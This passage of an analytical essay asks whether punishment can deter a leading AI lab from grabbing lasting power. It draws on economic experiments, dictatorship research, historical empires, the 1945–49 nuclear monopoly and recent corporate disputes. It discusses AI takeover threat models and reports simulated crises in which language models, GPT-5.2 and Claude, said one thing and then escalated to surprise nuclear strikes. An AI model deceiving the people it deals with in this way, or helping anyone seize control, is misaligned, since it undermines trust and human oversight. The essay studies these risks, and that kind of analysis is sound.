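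Punishment also has to target the right people. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public-goods games played by 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who contributed little, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some groups this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Results from Zurich or Nottingham therefore may not hold in every country with an AI industry.

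Retaliation is a further problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that the 50-round experiment limited how its subjects could punish. When players can retaliate, punishing can lower earnings even in long games. An AI company can retaliate, for example by moving its data centers abroad or by backing the opponents of the politicians who fined it.

In a game about wages and effort, Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that punishment raised cooperation only when it was severe and the punisher had publicly committed to it in advance. Otherwise the power to punish often backfired, partly because those who held it offered lower wages and relied on the threat of punishment instead. Many also set penalties that gave no proper incentive for high effort. The success of angry, improvised punishment in Zurich may therefore depend on the game. A government that waits until a lab has broken its word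 before deciding on a penalty risks being in a situation where such punishment backfires.

### When one side hits harder

The players in most of these games are equally strong, but a front-runner and everyone else would not be. Nikiforakis and colleagues gave one member of each group of four more effective punishment than the other three, while keeping the group's average effectiveness the same as in comparison groups of equals. A strong player might keep the others in line alone, or might free ride because the others could do less harm in return.

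Overall, the unequal groups cooperated as well as the equal ones. The strong players punished more and earned more, but contributed about as much as the weak ones. An earlier version of the paper, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2007), reported that strong players contributed less, so the finding of equal contributions may not be robust. Three weaker players could still punish the strong one, which makes this an experiment about a shared outcome.

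Strong players cooperate slightly less with partners who can punish them less. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015), 120 people played prisoner's dilemmas and earned £16.69 on average. Each game lasted 50 rounds, although players knew only that it would last between 20 and 100. After each round, players could pay one unit to take one unit from their partner if they were weak, or four if they were strong. Strong players cooperated in 84 percent of rounds with another strong player and in 78 percent with a weak one. Weak players also cooperated more with strong partners, in 77 percent of rounds compared with 70 percent with weak ones.

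The fall of six percentage points is modest, but the weak players still had some power. They could punish a little, stop cooperating or sit out a round, and they sat out 19 percent of rounds against strong partners. In this experiment, defectors mostly returned to cooperation when their partner had cooperated, and adding a punishment brought no visible further improvement.

The experiment in *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) came closest to the case of a front-runner whom nobody can punish. Hoeft and Mill divided 384 people in Bonn into groups of four for 30 rounds of a public-goods game. In each group, only one randomly chosen member could punish, and that member kept the role for the whole game. Punishing was free, and the others could not punish back. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher penalized someone who had contributed more than the punisher had.

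Most punishers (83.3 percent) did this at least once. On average, they contributed 9.38 tokens out of 20, while the people they could punish contributed 16.19. In the last round, the punishers cut their contributions by a further 4.3 tokens, while the others cut theirs by 1.6. Some punishers may have been contributing only to keep the rest of the group willing to contribute.

Letting people see what each person contributed helped in some groups, even though nobody could act on what they learned. Half of the punishers had enough power to wipe out everyone else's earnings. These punishers demanded on average 8.5 tokens more than they contributed when the others could see only the group's total, but 4.0 more when the others could see each person's contribution. Among punishers with less power, seeing individual contributions made no significant difference on average. Hoeft and Mill suggest that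 people with great power may come to treat it as a responsibility once others can see what they do.

Shame thus partly took the place of punishment here, but the students were sitting in the same laboratory as the people they were exploiting. Shame might be less of a restraint on someone surrounded by loyal staff. A lab leader can also avoid openness by keeping the best model internal.

### Language models with a short future

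AI systems may come to advise or act for the parties in a confrontation over AI, so it also matters how these systems behave when they can expect fewer future interactions. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the researchers told the models that chance and asked them to maximize their score.

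Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each and mutual defection 1, and a player who defected alone got 5. With these payoffs, the threat to stop cooperating forever works only if the match has at least an even chance of continuing, so cooperation can hold when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. The two models cooperated this often:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
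|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, and GPT-4o mini did the opposite. After each phase, strategies that scored above average gained copies and the others lost them. In the 75 percent tournament, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. When few further rounds are likely, this kind of competition can remove cooperative players even if many players start out well-meaning.

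These were small models, now well behind the frontier, and the researchers ran each tournament once, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between models may still carry over. Two models with the same instructions behaved alike when many more rounds were likely, but completely differently when the round was probably the last.

In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026), a strategy professor at King's College London, found a similar reversal within a single model. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini lead fictional nuclear powers through 21 crisis games. The models could announce one intention and do something else, and they remembered what the other side had done earlier in the game. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was reliably passive. It did what it announced and mostly avoided escalation, even while it was losing. In games with a deadline, it launched sudden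 and devastating nuclear attacks. In one of these, Gemini confidently predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, and GPT-5.2 annihilated it shortly afterward.

GPT-5.2's stated reasoning was that conventional means would probably not win back territory in time and that its survival was at stake, so it may not have been reacting to the lack of later punishment. That reasoning is closer to the case in which holding back is dangerous because a rival may take control first. Either way, its behavior in the open-ended games did not predict its behavior under a deadline.

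Claude's behavior showed that a good record can mislead even without a deadline. At low stakes it almost always did what it had announced, but once a conflict escalated, it regularly went further than that. Threats of retaliation also worked poorly. When one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time, and no model ever made a concession or surrendered.

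### The move that no subject has

In all these experiments, people had little to gain by behaving selfishly, and the models' choices affected only a score. A punisher in Bonn who contributed all 20 tokens instead of none gave up 10 tokens, or €3, and only if the experimenters paid out for that round. Many people will behave decently when it costs them only €3. Forsythe and colleagues found no change when they doubled the money, but they only went from $5 to $10. The behavior of real rulers who escaped punishment is better evidence about large prizes.

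The subjects are also mostly students, and experimenters assign power at random, whereas leaders of AI labs have competed for their positions for years. If that competition selects for ambition, the experiments understate the danger, but it could also select for people who care a great deal about their reputation.

A larger gap is that no player can abolish the game. The strongest punisher in Bonn had to face the same three people for 30 rounds and could not replace them, disarm an outside authority or keep that power after the session ended. These experiments can therefore inform estimates of how readily people punish and how they treat those who can't retaliate, but they have no equivalent of the break-even chance, because nobody can gamble on winning permanent control and face punishment if the attempt fails. An experimenter could quite easily add that option to a public-goods game by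 letting any member pay for a small chance to become the only punisher for all remaining rounds. This would show whether people start to gamble near the odds that the formula gives, though only with a few euros at stake.

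## Historical evidence on rulers and dominant states

Rulers, unlike laboratory subjects, can try to get rid of the people who might punish them. Dictators have tried this with their own allies, and empires with their neighbors. Most dictators fail, but states have succeeded more often than the best-known theory of international politics predicts.

### When a dictator's allies lose their threat

A dictator depends on generals, party bosses and security chiefs, who expect money and a share of power in return. No court can enforce the bargain. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), modeled the resulting conflict. The dictator can use the office to take power from the allies, and they can deter this only by threatening a coup. But they see only part of what the dictator does. A new guard unit or a surprising promotion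 may be harmless, or it may be a step in a power grab. If the allies let such a step pass, a later coup is less likely to succeed.

Two kinds of regime can emerge. In a *contested* dictatorship, the allies could still remove the leader, and the leader takes this into account. In an *established* one, the leader has gathered so much power that the allies can no longer credibly threaten a coup, even if they all keep their offices and titles.

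An invented example shows why small power grabs can work so well. Suppose a dictator's allies get 10 points if a coup succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 4 points if they do nothing. They will rebel only if a coup has more than a 40 percent chance of success. That chance starts at 70 percent and drops by 10 percentage points with each grab, and the allies have a 30 percent chance of noticing each one. The third grab lowers the chance of success to 40 percent, so the allies no longer gain by rebelling. Only the first two grabs are therefore risky, and the dictator's total risk of losing office is about 29 percent, assuming that a failed coup leaves the dictator safe. If the dictator instead tried to take everything openly on the first day, the allies would rebel at once and win 70 percent of the time.

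This makes small betrayals more worrying than they look one at a time. Once a company has secretly tilted twenty regulatory votes, the other players may no longer be able to punish it. The break-even chance still applies to an open attempt, but a patient lab leader could spend years raising the odds of success through steps too small for anyone to fight over.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* tracks the growth of leaders' personal power in dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. It uses eight signs, half in the party and civilian government and half in the armed forces, including promoting loyal officers, creating a private guard and turning the party's executive committee into a rubber stamp. On average, personal power grew fastest in a leader's first years, and its growth slowed after about twenty years. New dictators concentrated on the military more than on the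 party, so they dealt first with the people best able to remove them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also note that a failed coup weakens the threat of another one for a while.

Insiders often carry out their threat to overthrow a ruler. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites Svolik's count of 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by non-constitutional means after the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. According to *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016), about two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 fell by non-constitutional means. Insiders therefore overthrew a little under half of all dictators, while popular uprisings overthrew fewer than one in ten. If AI companies are at all similar, a lab leader has more to fear from senior engineers,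 the board and security officials than from the public.

Nobody can observe when a dictator becomes established, so length of rule has to serve as a rough sign. In the data McGovern uses, the median dictator lasted 3.5 years. The mean was 7.2 years because a few stayed for decades, and about 10 percent ruled for 20 years or more. That 10 percent is not the chance that a power grab succeeds, because many dictators probably fell before trying one, and some who lasted may have shared power faithfully.

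McGovern argues that many of the longest-serving dictators lasted because they betrayed their allies. A purge makes a coup more likely at first, but a dictator who survives that period has weaker, more dependent allies. A purge can help the dictator even if it destroys power the dictator had relied on. For example, if the dictator controls 40 units of power and the allies control 60, a purge that destroys 40 of the allies' units makes the regime much weaker but leaves the dictator with two thirds of the remaining power.

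Stalin is the standard example. Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, describes how Stalin began as a minor figure among better-known revolutionaries, defeated the other contenders one by one and finally made the main Soviet institutions subordinate to himself. Bukharin sided with Stalin against Trotsky, whose left wing of the party was purged first. When Stalin then purged Bukharin's right wing, the left could no longer help.

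A leader with a larger number of powerful allies isn't always easier to restrain. Anyone who leads a coup risks prison or death if it fails, while everyone else in the regime can benefit from a restrained dictator without taking that risk, so each is tempted to wait for another to act. The earlier estimate of a 93 percent chance that at least one of five partners would punish a defector doesn't account for this temptation.

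Total victory is still unusual. Egorov and Sonin report Newson and Trebbi's argument that many autocracies consist of factions that can't defeat each other. Egorov and Sonin also point out that executing or purging rivals leaves a leader much worse off if the regime later falls. A leader who has already done serious harm may therefore see no safe way back to restraint.

### Coalitions against a rising state

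Balance-of-power theory predicts that when a state tries to dominate its neighbors, they will arm and form alliances until they stop it. The usual example is modern Europe, where coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler. If the theory held everywhere, a state leading in AI could expect the others to unite against it, and the final-period argument would be much weaker.

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined the theory in eight case studies from outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, covers Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas and East Asia. Lasting dominance by one state was common in these systems. Where no state dominated, balancing was seldom the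 main reason.

Coalitions did form against dominant states, and some worked for a while. In 853 BCE an alliance that included Damascus and Israel fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and slowed its advance. The alliance later broke up, and Assyria took Damascus in 732 BCE and Israel's capital about ten years later. Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BCE, more than a century after Damascus fell. A Greek alliance did better and drove back Persia in 480 and 479 BCE, although only about thirty of the several hundred Greek city-states joined it.

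Victoria Hui's chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007) describes the worst failure, in which the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Qin had broken up opposing alliances with bribes and separate deals. Qi stayed out of the fighting while Qin took the other five states, so it had no potential allies left when Qin attacked it. Cologne, by contrast, turned down a separate deal from Bruges in 1358.

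Wohlforth and colleagues give several reasons why balancing failed. Each state preferred to let others do the resisting. States often could not tell which neighbor would become the main threat until it was too strong. Many also failed to copy the methods that had made the rising state powerful, because the necessary reforms threatened their elites. In these cases, the states that could have punished the rising power remained independent, and many had armies, but they did not act together in time.

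Conquerors more often stopped because they could not govern what they had taken than because hostile coalitions opposed them. An empire needs loyal officials, garrisons and tax collectors in every province, and these are expensive and may rebel. Forethought's warning that AI could replace soldiers and officials therefore matters between states as well as within them. If AI made conquered territory cheap to govern, it would weaken this limit on empires. Historically, new powers from outside the system could also upset an empire's dominance.

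In the main criticism, published in 2009, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objected that Wohlforth and colleagues had tested too rigid a version of balance-of-power theory. She argued that the theory predicts balancing only under certain conditions, which several of the ancient systems did not meet. Wohlforth and colleagues replied that they had tested the version most scholars accept. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory, but that there is a case for keeping a weak one.

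The criticism does limit what we can infer about AI. Today's great powers have satellites, spies and permanent alliances, so they can recognize a threat sooner than Qi could. Eight systems are also too few to estimate the probability that a coalition will form against a front-runner, but they show that nobody can count on one.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic weapons. If any modern state has had a chance at a decisive strategic advantage, this was probably it. But the monopoly was much less useful in practice than it sounds. The government's declassified figures for the stockpile are as follows:

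| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US atomic bombs** | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that each early American atomic bomb took 39 people more than two days to assemble, and that through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one. These bombers all belonged to a single unit in New Mexico and needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. The stockpile was so secret that President Truman did not learn its size until April 1947.

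Even a much larger attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

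Some prominent people nevertheless wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, argued soon after the war that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to build atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favored an early attack.

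The government had several reasons to reject this advice. It had brought most of its soldiers home, and the public did not want another war. Bombing would not have given it control over a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Many officials also had moral objections to starting a nuclear war. In 1946 the United States instead proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with penalties that no country could veto. Under this plan, the United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

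The episode is weak evidence about what a lab leader or a president would do with an AI system that could disarm everyone else. The United States still faced an opponent that could hurt its allies badly, and it had little chance of gaining control by force. The break-even formula predicts restraint in that situation, even from a fairly ambitious leader.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States little influence over Soviet behavior. Communists took power in Prague with Soviet backing in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States responded with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs.

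Britain was the closest ally of the United States, and its scientists had worked on the atomic bomb. Roosevelt had promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of it. This was partly an accident, because most members of Congress did not know about the promise. Even so, the government did not restore full cooperation once the promise came to light. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the two countries agreed to share nuclear weapons information again in 1958. This episode may be better evidence on whether promises survive a technological lead than the fact that the United States did not start a war while only it had the bomb. Britain remained an independent state and knew exactly what the United States had done, but it depended on American money and protection and had no means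 to punish the breach.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. At the time, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Soviet spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description of the American design. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a similar argument about AI, that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Copying a model's weights could also take much less time than copying the bomb did, since the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors.

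Bostrom discusses the monopoly in *Superintelligence* and suggests reasons a human organization might not exploit a decisive advantage. Its members may want only a limited amount of power, follow decision rules that don't aim for the best possible result, or be unsure how strong their position is. They may also fail to agree among themselves, or decide that a takeover isn't worth it. Most of these reasons apply more to a government than to a single determined lab leader, who has fewer colleagues to persuade. Better AI advice could also reduce the uncertainty.

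### How long technological leads have lasted

*Superintelligence* also has a table of the years in which countries acquired strategically important technologies. The first two countries were usually close together, as these examples show:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic bomb** | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| **Satellite** | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
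| **Human in space** | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| **Missile with several independently aimed warheads** | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Bostrom compares gaps of this size with how fast AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a few days or weeks, a project with an ordinary lead of a few months could finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

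The dates of countries' first successful nuclear tests can mislead about when one country could do much more damage than the other. The United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 but hardly any usable bombs, so its large advantage began later than its monopoly. The advantage also outlasted the monopoly. By the time the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the United States had 170, and for years afterwards the Soviet Union had few ways to deliver its own to American cities.

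The table also covers races between two superpowers that spent enormous sums to avoid falling behind. The third country to develop a technology often took far longer. China first put a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union, and most countries have never had any of these technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, a front-runner will soon face one or two equals again, but most of the states it has made promises to will never catch up.

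### The conquistadors and their allies

A short lead in technology has sometimes been enough for conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used the conquistadors to argue against the view that an AI system or its owner would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls that kind of model simplistic and reports that reading more history did not change his overall opinion.

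Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers, seized Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, giving Portugal control of important ports around the Indian Ocean. The Europeans had steel, horses and better ships, but they were not centuries ahead of the people they attacked. They also knew from experience how earlier conquests had worked, and they were willing to break their word. Pizarro's men invited the Inca emperor to a meeting, attacked him there, and later killed him even though he had paid an enormous ransom.

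An obvious objection is that the conquerors had help. About 98 percent of Cortés's army was native. Tlaxcala and other cities joined him because they hated Aztec rule, and Pizarro benefited from a civil war among the Incas. Smallpox also killed huge numbers of people in Mexico. Albuquerque had local help too, but disease can't explain his victories, because the Portuguese brought no comparable epidemic to Asia.

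Cortés's allies strengthen Kokotajlo's case by showing that a conqueror doesn't need to be stronger than everyone else if it can use some of its potential punishers against the others. Tlaxcala sided with Cortés against the Aztecs, the strongest power it knew, and helped a more dangerous one win. A leading AI company could similarly use states that fear China or the United States more than they fear the company. But Cortés also depended on his allies, which weakens the case. If Tlaxcala had changed sides in 1520, just after the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses, he would probably have lost everything.

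The evidence needs some caution because much of what we know about the conquest comes from the conquerors. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts present it as a just war and belittle the native population. Such accounts are likely to give the Spaniards' native allies too little credit. The famous cases are also the successful ones. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 soldiers to conquer it, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. Anyone judging from Cortés and Pizarro alone would greatly overestimate the chance of success.

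Conquerors who defeated an empire could also still be punished by their own side. Pizarro fell out with his partner Diego de Almagro over the spoils, and Pizarro's brother had Almagro executed in 1538. Three years later Almagro's supporters killed Pizarro. The Spanish king took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, much as states have brought trading companies under control. A lab leader who gained a decisive advantage with the help of engineers, soldiers or a government would also have partners with the power to punish, unless AI had already made those partners unnecessary.

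### Where the analogies fail

Every ruler and empire in these cases depended on people who could refuse, bargain or change sides. Stalin needed police officers, Qin needed farmers who would serve in its army, and Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans as allies. If AI can replace such people, future power grabs are likely to fail less often than past ones did.

Rivals may also have more trouble tracking a front-runner's progress. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, so a front-runner might face punishment before it had done anything. But Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have direct evidence of it. That would make a preventive attack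 less likely and give a front-runner more time to pull ahead.

There is no historical example of permanent control either. Stalin was as close to an established dictator as anyone has been, but after his death in 1953 the party leadership shared power again, and in 1964 it removed his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. The Qin empire collapsed within four years of its first emperor's death. Neither regime was what stochastic game theory calls an absorbing state, one that can never be left, because the leader's death allowed the distribution of power to change. The change came too late for the people Stalin had shot, but it mattered to those who outlived him. AI systems that kept enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler's death might prevent such a change.

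## Cases in which governments, boards and customers punished a company

Lab leaders run companies, so they have to deal with boards, contracts and courts, which Stalin and Cortés mostly did not. Disputes over powerful companies show that governments, boards and customers can quickly punish a company or its head, but can also quickly give up.

Deterrence can disappear if the punishers give up. The break-even formula assumed that a failed attempt hurts the leader in every later period. With the starting numbers, a leader who fails, gets 2 points for one period and then returns to the usual 10 collects 102.8 points in total, compared with 100 for restraint. The leader is then better off making an attempt even if it is certain to fail. If the punishment lasts two periods, the total falls to 96.3, and the leader is better off making an attempt only if its chance of success is above about 1 percent.

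### The East India Company, 1772–1858

In an August 2026 New York Times essay, *What It Took to Dismantle the Most Powerful Company in the World*, the historian William Dalrymple wrote that big technology companies are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was at its height. But no AI company has an army, while the East India Company had one of about 200,000 men by the early nineteenth century and a charter that allowed it to found colonies and wage war. The blog post *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes much of Dalrymple's essay.

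The East India Company conquered Bengal and taxed it heavily. Its negligence worsened a famine that killed perhaps a fifth of the population, and by 1772 the company had run out of money. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, because company stock supported British public credit and about 40 percent of the members of the House of Commons owned some. Parliament also punished the company that year through the Regulating Act, which limited dividends until the company repaid the loan and made the directors show the government their letters from India.

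Parliament also passed a law to help the East India Company sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. The law shows a legislature working for a company it was supposed to be disciplining. Dalrymple writes that it cost Britain 13 colonies, though that puts a lot of weight on one cause of the American Revolution.

Parliament took 85 years to finish punishing the East India Company. In 1784 it set up a board to supervise how the company governed India. Parliament also impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, and acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. The trial nearly bankrupted Hastings, and the company then gave him a pension. Edward Thurlow, who presided over the trial, said that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". The company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in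 1833. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown.

This punishment lasted, but it barely affected the company's owners. From 1833 until 1874, Indian taxpayers funded a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent a year for them. Indians, whom the company had treated worst, also came under another foreign ruler when its rule ended.

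Britain depended on the East India Company in 1773 because nobody else could govern Bengal. By the time the government took over in 1858, it had supervised the company's work for decades, and it kept most of the officials and soldiers. A state can therefore need an organization without needing its owners. A government that took over an AI company could try the same thing, provided the engineers stayed.

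### Jack Ma and Ant Group, 2020–23

In October 2020 Jack Ma was China's best-known businessman. He had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app Alipay had about a billion users. Ant was days away from the largest stock-market listing in history, which would have raised at least $34 billion and valued the company at more than $300 billion. In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, Ma accused Chinese regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops.

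The authorities treated Ma's speech as a challenge, although he had not broken a promise. They also objected to Ant's lending business, which arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books. Banks would therefore have suffered most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying.

The first penalty came ten days after the speech, when the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing on November 3. Regulators had summoned Ma the day before. Ma then stayed out of public view until January. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, and regulators made Ant reorganize as a financial company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the voting rights fell from more than half to about 6 percent. That July, regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy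 back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its value before the speech.

The punishment also hurt China. Alibaba lost well over half its market value, and investors became wary of Chinese technology companies. The government accepted these losses for more than two years. The government later softened, and in February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when Xi Jinping met the heads of private companies. But Ma did not regain control of Ant.

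Ma had retired as Alibaba's chairman in 2019 and held no executive post at Ant, so both companies could continue under their existing managers. The state could humble him without closing a payment app with a billion users.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, November 2023

A nonprofit board with no duty to investors controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. Altman had presented this as a safeguard. The board dismissed him on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors at the time, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

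OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in one meeting but reversed the decision within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

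Altman lost very little in the episode. He came back without a seat on the board and accepted an outside inquiry by a law firm, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Nearly all the employees threatened to leave at once, a kind of joint threat that medieval merchants needed a guild to organize. The board had to give in or run a company with almost no staff. The employees used the threat to reverse the board's punishment of Altman. Many of them admired him, and many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

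The board met three of the four conditions for punishment. It was independent, believed it had found misconduct, and was willing to act. It had the legal means to dismiss, but not the practical means to make a dismissal last. It had not prepared a successor or persuaded the staff, and because it refused to explain itself, neutral observers had no reason to take its side. A board with evidence it could publish might have done better.

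### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). At the end of February 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

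The government punished Anthropic within days of the company's final refusal, but the lawsuits were still going on nine months later. Two courts reached opposite results on two supply chain risk designations made under different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) summarizes both rulings. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

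Anthropic lost government business and some defense contractors as customers, but the punishment did not do it serious damage. By late September the company was preparing to go public at a valuation above $2 trillion, as Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Amodei, its chief executive, had dinner alone with Trump two days after the appeals ruling.

The government could impose this punishment because it could buy from other companies. It depended on Claude at first, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase the model out. Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) describes how the Pentagon moved to bring competing AI providers into its classified systems, which reduced its dependence on any single company.

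This case fits the repeated-game argument poorly. Under that argument, the prospect of later punishment makes companies keep their commitments, but here a powerful partner punished a company for keeping one. Such punishment lowers the value of restraint in the break-even formula, so a leader who expects to be punished even for restraint has less to lose by trying for control. If restraint brings 8 points per period instead of 10 and the other starting numbers stay the same, the break-even chance falls from 14 percent to about 10 percent.

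The government would say instead that it did not want to depend in wartime on a supplier that could change or withhold its product. A supplier did something close to that in Ukraine a few months later.

### Starlink in Ukraine, October 2026

SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, runs the Starlink satellite network and a military version called Starshield. Ukrainian units mount the terminals on vehicles and drones. On the night of October 13, new restrictions disconnected terminals that moved too fast. Troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Mukhina (2026), in *SpaceX restricts Starlink for Ukraine’s troops*, gives the limit as 100 miles per hour and says it came without warning. The limit also weakened air defense, because Ukraine uses fast drones to intercept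 Russian ones.

Who ordered the slowdown is in dispute. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, at first said that the US government decides such limits. *Musk pushed Trump to slow Starlink in Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that Musk had urged Trump to restrict the speeds. Five days later, *Musk 'personally ordered' slowdown of Ukraine's military satellite link* (Miller, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Musk himself gave the order. After ten days of blaming Washington, Musk wrote that SpaceX had "simply enforced" its terms by closing a gap that Ukrainian troops had used for drone strikes (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* treats this as an admission. A few days later, Newsweek still considered it unclear who gave the order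 and on whose authority.

The customers' response was mostly verbal. Poland had supplied 29,500 terminals and pays tens of millions of dollars a year for Ukraine's service. Poland's foreign minister publicly asked Musk, "Are you playing politics with your products again?" Poland also told Musk that his European customers were watching him. It did not threaten a specific penalty in either remark. Newsweek observes that a supplier has the most influence when its customers have no clear alternative.

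Trump announced an end to the restrictions, but on October 23 Ukrainian military sources said the slowdown continued, according to dpa-AFX's *Kiew* (2026). The next day Ukraine's defense ministry confirmed that full speed was back, according to Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026). The matter may not have been settled, since in mid-November President Zelensky was again asking the United States for full restoration, according to dpa-AFX's *Selenskyj fordert von USA Ende der Starshield-Drosselung* (2026).

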